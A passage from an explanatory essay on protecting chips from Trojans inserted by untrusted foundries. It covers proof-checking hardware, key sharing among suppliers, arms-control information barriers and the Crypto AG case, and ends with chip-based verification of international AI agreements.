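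Logic locking does not check whether the foundry has changed the chip. The correct key restores the original function, but a Trojan with its own trigger can remain in place. A Trojan could also leak the key, which would let the foundry unlock surplus chips or study the full design.

Locking can also create a weakness. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* examined three types of lock on open-source encryption circuits. Some wrong locking keys changed the circuit so that secret data reached its outputs. A single malicious key could expose more than 70% of the encryption key, and an attacker who also controlled other inputs could obtain all of it. Designers of an encryption chip would therefore have to keep the correct locking key secret and also prevent anyone from loading a different one.

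## Computing reliably on chips from factories one does not trust

Split manufacturing and logic locking are meant to keep the foundry from understanding the circuit. Designers can instead give the foundry the whole design, accept that the finished chip may contain a Trojan, and use other hardware to catch or outvote its wrong outputs. This doesn't prevent copying or overproduction, but it can protect against random Trojans as well as targeted ones.

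The simplest method is to order the same chip from two foundries and compare the outputs. It fails if both foundries insert the same Trojan. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016), in *Verifiable ASICs*, thought such collusion quite possible because they counted only 13 advanced foundries, in five countries.

### A fast chip that proves its answers

Wahby and colleagues proposed pairing a fast chip from an advanced, untrusted foundry with a slow chip from a trusted foundry that has old equipment. The fast chip, called the prover, computes each answer along with a proof that the answer is correct, and the slow chip, called the verifier, checks the proof. The verifier accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones with near certainty, whatever the untrusted foundry did to the prover.

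In the systems that existed in 2016, producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as computing the answer, and usually over 10 million times. The researchers hoped that newer transistors could make up for this. By a standard rule, the energy an operation needs falls with the cube of the transistor's size, so moving from 350 nm to 7 nm cuts it by a factor of 50³, or 125,000. They required the two chips in their system, Zebra, to use fewer resources together than a single chip from the trusted foundry that did the computation directly.

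### How the verifier avoids repeating the work

Zebra handles arithmetic circuits, whose gates add or multiply whole numbers modulo a large prime. The gates form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The verifier knows the inputs and the claimed outputs. It reduces the claim about the outputs to a claim about the layer before, then repeats this until it has a claim about the inputs, which it can check itself.

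The following equation links two neighbouring layers:

V(g) = Σ [add(g,a,b) · (W(a) + W(b)) + mult(g,a,b) · W(a) · W(b)]

V(g) is the output of gate g, and W(a) and W(b) are the outputs of gates a and b in the layer before. The function add(g,a,b) is 1 if g adds the outputs of a and b, and 0 otherwise; mult does the same for multiplication. The sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b. The protocol turns V, W, add and mult into polynomials that match the original functions at every gate and are also defined at points that correspond to no gate. One wrong gate output changes a layer's polynomial almost everywhere, so checking a single random point will very probably expose the error.

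The verifier still needs to check a huge sum, which it does with the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover claims that f(x,y) = x + y + 2xy adds up to 6 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, s(x) = 4x + 1. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 6.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and computes s(5) = 21. The prover must now show that f(5,0) + f(5,1) = 21.
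3. The prover sends f(5,y) = 11y + 5. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 21.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, which gives 38, and checks directly that f(5,3) = 38.

If the prover claims a sum of 7, it has to send a wrong polynomial in step 1, such as 5x + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the wrong polynomial gives the right value for at most one of the p numbers the verifier might pick. For any other number, the prover has to defend a new false claim in the next round, where it faces the same problem.

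In Zebra, the last step produces a claim about the previous layer. With d layers of G gates and |y| outputs, the probability that a wrong answer passes is below (⌈log₂|y|⌉ + 5d · log₂G)/p. For 20 layers of 16,384 gates, 16,384 outputs, and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is about 6 in 10¹⁶. Extra computing power does not help the prover cheat, but knowing the random numbers in advance would.

### When the proof saves energy

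In Zebra's simplified cost model, the verifier performs about 7d · log₂G + 6G multiplications, or 100,000 for the circuit above. Computing the circuit directly takes 164,000 if half the gates are multipliers, so the verifier saves only about 40%. Most of its work goes into processing the inputs and outputs, so it saves more on circuits with more layers.

Wahby and colleagues compared a verifier at 350 nm with a prover at 7 nm. They simulated the designs without manufacturing either chip, and extrapolated from 45 nm to 7 nm. They counted the energy for calculation, traffic between the chips, storage, random numbers and the link to the operator. They tested a number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform used in signal processing, and multiplication on Curve25519, an elliptic curve that many encryption protocols use. The table adds up their figures for one run of the protocol.

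| Computation | Verifier's energy (µJ) | Prover's energy (µJ) | Prover's area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transform, 64 points | 381 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Transform, 1,024 points | 2,730 | 16 | 24 |
| Transform, 8,192 points | 17,100 | 222 | 197 |
| Curve25519, 170 in parallel | 32,200 | 262 | 57 |
| Curve25519, 682 in parallel | 92,300 | 1,330 | 119 |
| Curve25519, 1,147 in parallel | 145,000 | 2,550 | 200 |

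The prover always uses less than 2% of the energy, so the newer transistors do make up for the extra work of producing the proof. The prover's size is a tighter limit, because the researchers allowed at most 200 mm² per chip. Zebra used roughly as much energy as direct computation on the 1,024-point transform and a half to a third as much on larger ones. It also used about half as much for several hundred curve operations in parallel, but they all had to use the same secret number. Zebra compared less well on the chip area needed for a given speed.

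Zebra therefore outperforms a chip made entirely at the trusted foundry only if that foundry is more than a decade behind the untrusted one and the computation consists naturally of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. Comparisons, operations on single bits and memory look-ups make the arithmetic circuit very large. An AES encryption engine, which works on bits and bytes, would probably be better made entirely at the trusted foundry.

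The required gap also makes Zebra more useful to a country with very old factories than to the United States. Wahby and colleagues mention India, whose domestic technology was then at 800 nm. By the cube rule, moving from 12 nm, where GlobalFoundries stopped, to 3 nm gives only a 64-fold saving. This figure is rough, because the names of recent nodes no longer match physical dimensions.

### What Zebra's owner must trust

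The owner must trust the verifier, the people who join the two chips, and a supply of precomputed numbers. For each run, the verifier needs the values of the wiring polynomials, add and mult, at its random points. Computing them takes about 12 to 15 operations per gate, which is far more work than running the circuit once. In Zebra, a trusted party computes them beforehand and delivers them on encrypted hard drives. At 10,000 runs a second, a 10-terabyte drive holds enough for about a day. Thousands of verifiers can use the same numbers, so they don't have to be computed separately for each one.

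A prover that learned those numbers could forge a proof, so the owner has to isolate each prover from everything except its verifier. This may require shielding and separate power supplies. Zebra protects the integrity of the answers but doesn't hide the data from the prover, so only the isolation stops the prover from leaking it. The prover could also leak data through the timing of its replies, unless the verifier releases results on a fixed schedule. If the prover stops or sends bad proofs, the verifier can shut the system down but cannot supply the missing answer.

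### Giraffe and later proof hardware

A year later, several of the same researchers called the daily hard drives a "preposterous assumption". In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), they presented Giraffe and counted the preparation as part of the work it requires. Giraffe uses a protocol from *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) that was designed for running the same computation on many sets of data. The preparation depends only on the wiring, so doing it once is enough for every copy of the computation.

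In simulations with the same two nodes, Giraffe used less energy than direct computation once about 30 copies ran in parallel, and three to five times less as the number of copies grew. It could handle over 500 times as many curve operations as Zebra in the same chip area. It can also divide a program and send only the suitable parts to the prover, which made an image-matching task feasible. But the technology gap still has to be large, and the chips can cost more to manufacture than a direct design even when they use less energy.

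Other kinds of proof cover a wider range of computations. The Zebra team spent several months trying to build hardware for SNARKs, short proofs that need no back-and-forth between the chips, but could not find an efficient design. Engineers have since published several accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs, which can also hide the prover's data. *zkPHIRE* (2025) presents one and cites others going back to PipeZK in 2021, while *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) considers such hardware for proofs about AI. Faster provers could widen the choice of computations and reduce the chip area needed, but they would do little to reduce Zebra's energy use, nearly all of which comes from the old verifier chip.

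### Dividing a key among suppliers

A chip that leaks its encryption key can still give correct answers, so a proof that the answers are correct does not reveal the leak. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) addressed this with Myst, a device in which each key is shared among chips from different suppliers, so that no chip ever holds a whole key.

Myst relies on a public point P on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply P by a secret number, but working back from the result to the number is infeasible. Three chips create a key as follows:

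1. Each chip picks a random secret xᵢ, computes Yᵢ = xᵢ · P, and sends the others a hash of Yᵢ, a short fingerprint that commits the chip to that value.
2. When all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their values and check them against the hashes.
3. The sum Y = Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ becomes the public key. The private key is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which no chip computes.

Without the hashes, a malicious chip could wait for the other two values and then set its own so that the total matched a private key it already stored.

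To encrypt a message M, a sender picks a random number r and computes C₁ = r · P and C₂ = M + r · Y. To decrypt it, each chip returns −xᵢ · C₁, and the host, the computer that made the request, adds the three results to C₂. The three results sum to −r · Y, which cancels the r · Y in C₂ and leaves M.

The prototype had 120 commercial smartcard chips on one board, in 40 groups of three. A decryption took 119 milliseconds and a signature took 517 milliseconds. Groups of up to ten chips were less than 1% slower at decryption than a single chip, because the chips work at the same time. Creating a key took about 300 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one. Together, the 40 groups performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

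Myst keeps the key secret as long as one chip in the group is honest. Even if all of them are malicious, the key is safe unless they pool their shares. Mavroudis and colleagues put the probability that a group is secure at 1 − qᵏ, where q is the chance that a given chip is bad and k is the number of chips. If q is 10%, a group of three chips has a 0.1% chance of being insecure.

The formula assumes that the suppliers are independent. If there is a 1% chance that one attacker controls all three, the risk is at least 1%, ten times what the formula gives. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, also object that there is no accepted way to estimate q and that it is hard to find many independent foundries. Both objections are fair, but they matter less if the owner has a specific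 reason to think that two suppliers would not cooperate with each other, for example because they answer to rival governments.

The owner must also trust whoever selects the chips and writes their software. A trusted site can load the software without learning any secrets, because the chips create their keys later. An attacker who takes over an authorised host could request decryptions and signatures but could not extract the key.

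Myst mainly protects secrecy. A chip that broadcasts its share by radio reveals nothing useful unless the other chips leak theirs too. One honest chip also prevents forged signatures, but a malicious one can spoil a result by returning a wrong share. Anyone can use the public key to detect a bad signature, but detecting a bad decryption share would require an additional proof from each chip.

Any single chip can also halt its group by not responding. The owner could let any two of the three chips use the key, so that the group would keep working if one stopped, but then two colluding chips could steal the key. Spare groups help when chips wear out, but a malicious supplier whose chips are in every group could halt them all.

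### Testing a chip a secret number of times

A Trojan can escape testing by waiting until the chip has run a certain number of times (a time bomb) or receives a particular input (a cheat code). *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) presents a way to limit both kinds of Trojan, even if one dishonest manufacturer makes all the main chips.

To guard against time bombs, a trusted tester runs each chip a secret, random number of times between 1 and t before the owner uses it for n runs. The manufacturer has to set the bomb without knowing when testing will end. The tester rejects the chip if the bomb goes off during testing and produces a wrong output, and a bomb set too late goes off only after the owner has stopped using the chip. The chance that it goes off while the owner is using the chip is at most n/t, or 0.1% for up to a million tests and 1,000 uses.

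A small trusted circuit, called the master, protects against cheat codes by splitting every input into random-looking shares and giving them to three chips. In the version Bronchain and colleagues built, the chips first generate three random bits, α₁, α₂ and α₃, whose XOR is 0. To share a bit v, the master computes xᵢ = v ⊕ αᵢ for each of them. The first chip holds α₁ and x₃, the second α₂ and x₁, and the third α₃ and x₂. Any two chips together hold enough to recover v, but the bits on a single chip look random. An attacker who chooses the system's input therefore cannot send a chip its cheat code, and the chip's inputs do not reveal whether it is being tested or in real use.

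The three chips compute on their shares, exchanging messages through the master, which then recombines the result. For more protection, the owner can run λ such groups and have the master take a majority vote. Bronchain and colleagues give the probability of a wrong output during the n uses as at most

(4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉

With the same million tests and 1,000 uses, five groups reduce this to about 6 in 100 million. A chip that stops responding is outvoted just like one that gives a wrong answer, so the design also guards against time bombs that halt the system. The guarantee holds for only n runs.

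Ateniese, Kiayias and colleagues independently developed related designs in *Secure Outsourcing of Circuit Manufacturing* (2016). One approach divides a computation among several manufacturers but, unlike that of Dziembowski's team, depends on some of them being honest. Later researchers also group the work with Zebra because it includes designs in which an untrusted chip proves that its answers are correct.

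Bronchain and colleagues built one group of three reprogrammable chips and a master from $120 worth of parts. The group encrypted data with AES at 2.3 million bits a second. The master needs only a few hundred gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published AES circuits, so inspecting it thoroughly is more realistic than inspecting the whole system.

They also estimated that 13 groups, after a week of testing, could encrypt a billion bits with a 2⁻⁸⁹ chance of a wrong output. That estimate appears to assume links between the chips 20 times faster than the prototype's. At the measured speed, the same formula gives about 2⁻⁵⁹, still extremely small. In 2020, after the prototype appeared, Dziembowski and colleagues corrected the statement of a theorem in their paper, so anyone relying on these exact figures should check them against the revised version.

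The guarantee covers only digital Trojans, which receive their triggers and send their output through the chip's normal connections. Bronchain and Standaert contrast these with physical Trojans, which use side channels such as electromagnetic emissions. A radio signal could trigger the Trojans in every chip at once, no matter how long the owner had tested the chips. If one manufacturer made all the chips, two chips could also broadcast their shares and reveal the data. The design protects integrity and, as long as no chip leaks data through a side channel, secrecy.

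### Comparing copies without cryptography

Both the proofs and the divided computation require chips much more complex than the original design. In *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues asked how much protection an owner could get from ordinary copies of a chip. Their trusted master sends each input to some of 12 copies and raises an alarm if the outputs differ. After up to T tests of each copy, this comparison will probably expose any Trojan that gives wrong answers on much more than 1/T of inputs. The researchers suspect that two copies would be enough, but have not proved it.

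The method cannot do much better than that. A manufacturer could make every copy give the same wrong answer on one in a million inputs, chosen at random. The copies' outputs would always match, and a million random tests would miss the fault 37% of the time. The proof also requires that the circuit keep no memory between runs and that the inputs be independent of one another.

A sensor that averages many readings could tolerate an occasional error of this kind, but a military radio's encryption chip could not, because the Trojan could leak the key through the chip's rare wrong outputs.

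## What two rivals would need from a shared factory, and what arms control tried

The methods described so far serve an owner who distrusts a factory. Two rival states may also need a chip that both accept. Suppose they have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads and want a device that confirms each one is genuine by measuring its radiation. The host state, which owns the warhead, fears a Trojan that leaks the weapon's design, while the inspector from the other state fears one that reports a fake as genuine.

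Arms-control researchers have worked on such devices for more than thirty years. They call them information barriers because the devices hide their measurements and show only whether the warhead passed. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton researcher, explains the inspector's worry in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). If you own the weapon, build the machine and control the site, he says, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

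### What each side has to be able to check

Either state can refuse to use a device it doesn't trust, so the design has to satisfy both. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) sets out what this requires. Neither side may include a "black box", a part that the other does not fully understand. The documentation must be complete enough for an outsider to build a copy. The device must hold no secrets when it is switched off.

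Each side also wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because anyone left alone with it could change it, but only one side can be last. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, therefore counts whoever last had sole control of a piece of equipment as its provider. If the host buys a commercial computer and keeps it until the inspection, the inspector should treat it as the host's product. The same applies to a chip from a factory that both sides trust if one of them then stores it alone.

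For a shared chip, these conditions mean that each state must be able to use its own people and instruments to rule out a Trojan planted by the other, without relying on the other's account of what the chip contains. Neither should have to let the other hold a secret that controls the chip. Each also needs a supply of chips that the other cannot cut off, though this matters less for a handful of inspection devices than for equipment that uses many chips.

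MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the US nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, assume that both states want the agreement to succeed. They expect reciprocity to help, since each host will be the inspector on the next visit. Reciprocity may discourage petty obstruction, but a state that values a hidden warhead more than the treaty would still have a reason to cheat.

### How the earlier remedies fare between rivals

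Accreditation fails for two rivals because one government grants the clearances and conducts the audits. Its rival could send its own security staff to vet the plant, but the plant would then be jointly supervised.

Split manufacturing hides part of the design from the first foundry, but two rivals would each want to read the whole design, because neither should accept a chip with wiring it has never seen. If one state's foundry made the transistors and the other's added the upper wiring, the first state would therefore know what every gate was for and could put a Trojan in the lower layers. The second could look for the Trojan when the wafers arrived, but it would then be relying on inspection, rather than the split, for protection.

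If only one state holds the locking key, it can refuse to activate the chips, and the other cannot be sure what the unlocked circuit will compute. If each state holds half of the key, either can stop the other from activating the chips. Giving both states the whole key also gives it to the one that runs the foundry, so the lock no longer provides any protection.

Methods that check a chip's behaviour suit rivals better. Each state could make its own verifier for a proof system like Zebra, or supply one of the chips that share a key in Myst. Each could also compare finished chips with the agreed layout under its own microscope, without having to trust the other's claims.

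### Crypto AG, a neutral supplier with secret owners

Rivals might instead buy from a company in a neutral country, but another government could secretly own it. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020). In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company.

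*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, describes how Crypto AG exported both "strong" machines and "weak" ones, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with realistic effort. The delegation notes that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign intelligence services a reason to hide behind them.

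Swiss investigators could not establish whether the company's machines had been tampered with, even after a warning from a former insider. In 1977 its former head of research told the federal police that the company belonged to German and American intelligence and deliberately weakened the machines it exported. The army's signals office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, but did not get one, from a neighbouring state, until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the machine's circuit did not match the user manual. The police investigated again in 1994 and questioned 21 people, only two of whom could describe any tampering. They could trace the company's ownership no further than a foundation in Liechtenstein.

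The Swiss foreign intelligence service had already learned, in autumn 1993, who owned the company, but it told the police that it had no such indications. It began collecting technical details so that it could break the weak machines itself, and later did so with American consent. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the delegation's summary, the service did not inform the responsible minister.

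The delegation assumes that Swiss authorities never received weak machines. It thinks it was important that they could check the machines they bought and even influence their design. It says this is possible only with suppliers that develop and build in Switzerland, and concludes that the government cannot responsibly buy encryption from foreign suppliers. A rival state could reasonably reach the same conclusion about a shared chip.

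But foreign customers depended on Crypto AG for both design and manufacture. If a neutral factory made a chip to the rivals' own design and let both examine the results, a secret owner would have much less opportunity to cheat. The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on a supplier's neutrality, but weaker evidence against using a neutral factory whose chips both sides can inspect.

### A factory with staff from both sides

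The two states could also put their own staff in one factory to watch each other. A modern plant would cost billions of dollars, and whoever owned the manufacturing process would have to reveal it to a rival. An older process would reduce both problems. The state where the factory stood could still close it, so both would want to stockpile finished chips at home.

Arms control offers some evidence on shared sites, though none from chip plants. In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned how to monitor plants that would turn classified weapon parts into ordinary nuclear fuel. Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the planners thought such plants would have to be built to designs all parties had agreed on, though they never discussed specific designs.

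Britain and Norway tested how much visitors can learn at a secret site. In December 2010 Norwegian experts played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two governments, reports that for security reasons the hosts gave the visitors no building plans and would not explain how the warhead containers were made. The visitors could not work out whether material might leave by another route. They also worried that the host could falsify a measurement. At a workshop in 2011, delegates thought a purpose-built site might make inspections easier but might cost too much.

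A state joining a shared chip factory would face the same difficulty if its rival kept parts of the process secret. The joining state's staff could guard the doors and watch the wafers but still not know whether a particular manufacturing step was necessary.

### An open design

Both states would need to read the whole design, whoever makes the chip. Brotz, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes how they could check it. They first agree on requirements that list everything the equipment may do, and any other function is forbidden. They then check the circuit diagram against the requirements, the netlist against the approved diagram, and the layout against the approved netlist.

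Some of these comparisons can be exact. The software in a device, for example, must match the agreed copy bit for bit. Others test whether two different descriptions describe the same function, and usually leave some doubt. Brotz writes that the tools for such comparisons are often still a research topic or do not exist. The paper's example is a circuit board, but a chip passes through similar stages. Brotz suggests adapting the software that chip manufacturers already use to catch design errors.

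Each state should run these checks with its own software, because a shared program, if compromised, could hide the same flaw from both. An open design lets the foundry fit a Trojan to the circuit, so the states must also be able to find the Trojan after manufacture or make it harmless.

### One chip from each side

If both states have suitable foundries, each can make the agreed chip itself. They then give the two chips the same inputs and compare the outputs. Neither state has to trust the other, and each controls its own supply of chips. Rivals are unlikely to collude, but the chips could still give the same wrong answer if a third party had compromised both, perhaps through design software both states used.

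A mismatch would show that something was wrong, but not which chip was at fault. A state that wanted to obstruct the agreement could cause a mismatch. The state with the older factories would also limit how fast the pair could work.

An information barrier poses a further problem, because either chip could leak data even if their outputs match. The host would have to let the inspector's chip process measurements of its warhead and be certain that the chip could not transmit them.

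In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) avoid this by dividing the device differently. The device's "red" side processes the secret measurement and passes a harmless result to a "black" side, which communicates with the user. The host provides the red hardware, but the inspector provides the firmware, the program that runs on it. Each state also brings its own black side.

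The inspector therefore puts no hardware near the secret data, and the host does not write the program that judges the warhead. The inspector still has to rule out red hardware that ignores the firmware and always reports a pass, and the host has to check that the firmware does not hide secrets in results that look harmless.

### Choosing copies at random

MacArthur and colleagues use random selection to get round the problem of who examines the device last:

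1. Both states design the device together.
2. The host examines several identical copies in private and approves them all.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares.
4. The inspector's experts examine the copy at home in any way they like.
5. Both sides test the copy that stayed with the host.
6. They use that copy to measure the warhead.

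The host has approved every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the inspector picks. The inspector is never alone with the working copy, but the host cannot know in advance which copies will leave the country. Geelhood (2001) had already listed random selection and private tests of duplicates among the ways to authenticate such equipment.

Suppose there are ten copies and the host has tampered with five. The chance that the inspector uses a bad copy and takes home a good one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the inspector takes home three copies, the host does best by altering only two, and succeeds about 13% of the time. Even if the inspector examined all nine other copies, the host would have a 10% chance of success, because it could alter a single copy and hope that the inspector chose it for the measurement. Only making more copies would lower that minimum.

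The same reasoning applies to chips from a shared factory. If a of N chips are altered and inspectors destroy k of them, chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains no altered chip is

C(N − a, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table gives results for a batch of 100 chips from which inspectors destroy 20. The last column assumes that they recognise an altered chip only half the time, which is how often Puschner's team found replaced cells at 28 nm.

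| Altered chips in the batch | Chance of missing them with perfect inspection | Chance of missing them if inspection works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 32% | 59% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 34% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 11% |

With ten altered chips, inspectors would have to destroy 25 to bring the chance of missing them all below 5%, and 36 to bring it below 1%. The risk is smaller if the states need only one working chip. After 20 clean samples, a chip chosen at random from the other 80 has a one in eight chance of being altered. Overall, the cheating state has about a 1.2% chance of both escaping detection and getting an altered chip into the device.

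A change to the masks or the layout file affects all 100 chips, so one sample is enough if inspection can reveal the change. But the microscope might miss a lookalike cell or altered dopants in every sample, in which case destroying all 100 chips would reveal no more than destroying one. The last column of the table is therefore optimistic, because it treats each failure to spot a Trojan as independent of the others.

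Neither state should control which chips are sampled. Each could commit to a secret number by publishing its hash, as the chips in Myst do, and they could then add the numbers to choose the samples. They would also have to guard the remaining chips, since a swap after the selection would defeat the procedure. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities are not well understood.

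### The Trilateral Initiative

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, aimed to let the IAEA permanently monitor plutonium from American and Russian weapons without learning weapon secrets. The planners considered having the agency confirm that each item was a real warhead or a particular component, but judged that this raised much greater security concerns. They settled for having the agency check plutonium in classified forms without establishing that it came from a warhead.

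The method checked each sealed item for three agreed attributes. The item had to contain plutonium, have at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and hold more than a minimum mass of plutonium. Gamma-ray and neutron detectors took the measurements behind an information barrier, and inspectors saw only a pass or a fail.

The planners based their sampling on 1% of the monitored stock because they thought diverting about that much could signal a strategic change. If ten containers in a store of 1,000 were false, inspectors would have to measure about 260 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Unlike imaging a chip, measuring a container does not destroy it.

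By November 2001 Russia and the United States had nearly settled on a model agreement, according to Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative. The new Bush and Putin administrations gave the project less support, and the parties closed it in 2002. They called it a success and left each state to negotiate its own arrangement with the IAEA. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar in Vienna, says those negotiations never took place.

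The initiative's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. At the seminar, however, Shea named one unresolved issue, which was how one party could authenticate a measuring instrument without making the others trust it less. The parties had probably shown that the measurements could work, but not that every party could trust the electronics.

### The UK–Norway device

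Britain and Norway took up the problem of the electronics in 2007, in the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They designed an information barrier together and built two prototypes, one in each country, as Hoibraten (2011) describes. The device showed a green light if the expected material was present and a red light if it was not. The early version was built to detect cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material that would reveal no secrets.

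The partners later adapted the device to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed limit. In autumn 2012 they tested it on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. They then improved the analysis and tested it on standard samples in 2014. To learn which kind of software was easier to authenticate, they also wrote one version in the programming language Ada and another in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor carries out.

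In 2015 the two governments called the device a research tool and wrote that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. They thought joint design had helped, but that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and guarding it afterwards was elaborate and slow. Because the device used standard commercial components, designing it together did not give the partners joint control over how its chips were made.

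The partners were allies, which made cooperation easier than it would be between rivals. They distinguished trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence in one's own ability to detect cheating. A good inspection system should provide that confidence even where there is little trust.

### A processor from before the problem existed

Kütt and Glaser (2019) write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no information barrier had yet satisfied both sides at once, which they blame on distrust of the electronics. Their answer was to use a processor whose makers could not have known it would be used to inspect warheads.

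Kütt and Glaser chose the MOS 6502, which dates from the 1970s and powered many early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors, while current processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed it, worked out its complete circuit and built a replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser think it may be the best-understood processor. Earlier devices used far more complex hardware or software, as the examples in the table show.

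| Device | Processor | Clock speed | Software platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device for the Trilateral Initiative | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| UK–Norway device | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| Glaser's team, first device (2015) | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Kütt and Glaser, second device | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe ROM |

The second device is an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit boards and a standard radiation detector. It first measures an item that both sides accept as genuine and sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy ranges. The result is the template. It then measures each new item in the same way and calculates

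χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Tᵢ is the template's count in range i and Mᵢ is the new count. If the template had 10,000 counts in one range and the new item 10,300, that range would add 9 to the total. An item passes if the total stays below a limit that the two states have agreed.

The researchers used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and cobalt-60 with a little caesium-137 as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and a limit of 100 clearly separated the two groups. At the radiation levels they expect in a real inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes. The whole program takes about 4,000 bytes.

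A chip's age offers protection only if the chip really is old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and a cheating state could put a modern chip with many more transistors into an old package. Kütt and Glaser left this problem for later work, and suggested X-ray microscopy or direct proof of a chip's age. The prototype also depends on other components, including a separate chip that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. A Trojan in that chip could falsify the data before they reached the processor. The researchers have not tried the device on a warhead.

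The approach works because the calculation is tiny. Two states that needed a fast modern chip could not run the main computation on a 6502, but they might use something similarly simple to compare two outputs or control access to a larger chip.

### Doing without trusted electronics

Other researchers try to avoid the problem by moving the sensitive part of the measurement out of digital hardware. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, argue that even a careful check of the transistors may not be enough, because someone can tamper with hardware below that level. They built a passive sensor from material that, they write, the parties can easily authenticate. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes a check for high explosives that uses an analogue information barrier. Such methods suit a single physical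 measurement and would not help states that need a shared chip for general computing.

Any of these devices would be useful only under an agreement, and prospects for one have worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The *Annotated Bibliography* (2026) from CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises a speech in which the American official Thomas DiNanno said the expiry forced the United States to move beyond older ideas of arms control.

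## Jointly trusted chips for checking AI agreements

A 1970s processor can compare two radiation measurements, but it could not keep up with a modern data centre. That would be a problem if rival states agreed to limit artificial intelligence and wanted to check each other's compliance. The United States and China, for example, might agree to cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Each state would want reliable reports on what the other's chips were doing.

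Researchers have started to design equipment for this, and the AI industry has shown some interest. In July 2026, people at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by amodo, a company that develops verification hardware.

Most proposals focus on chips because they are physical, countable and made by very few suppliers (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). But most of those suppliers are on the American side. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. China would have reason to fear that a reporting mechanism inside them served Washington, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips such as Huawei's.

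The roles resemble those in a warhead inspection. The host, which runs the data centre, fears that the equipment will be used to steal its models or shut down its chips. The inspector fears that the equipment will report compliance regardless of what the chips are doing.

### Recording the work on the AI chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early proposal in which the AI chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

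The inspector would have to trust that the firmware was running as designed on a chip the host controlled. Recent Nvidia chips have a related feature, confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator and lets the chip sign a statement about the code it is running, using a private key built into the hardware. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Similar features from Intel and AMD have a poor security record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in them in 2024.

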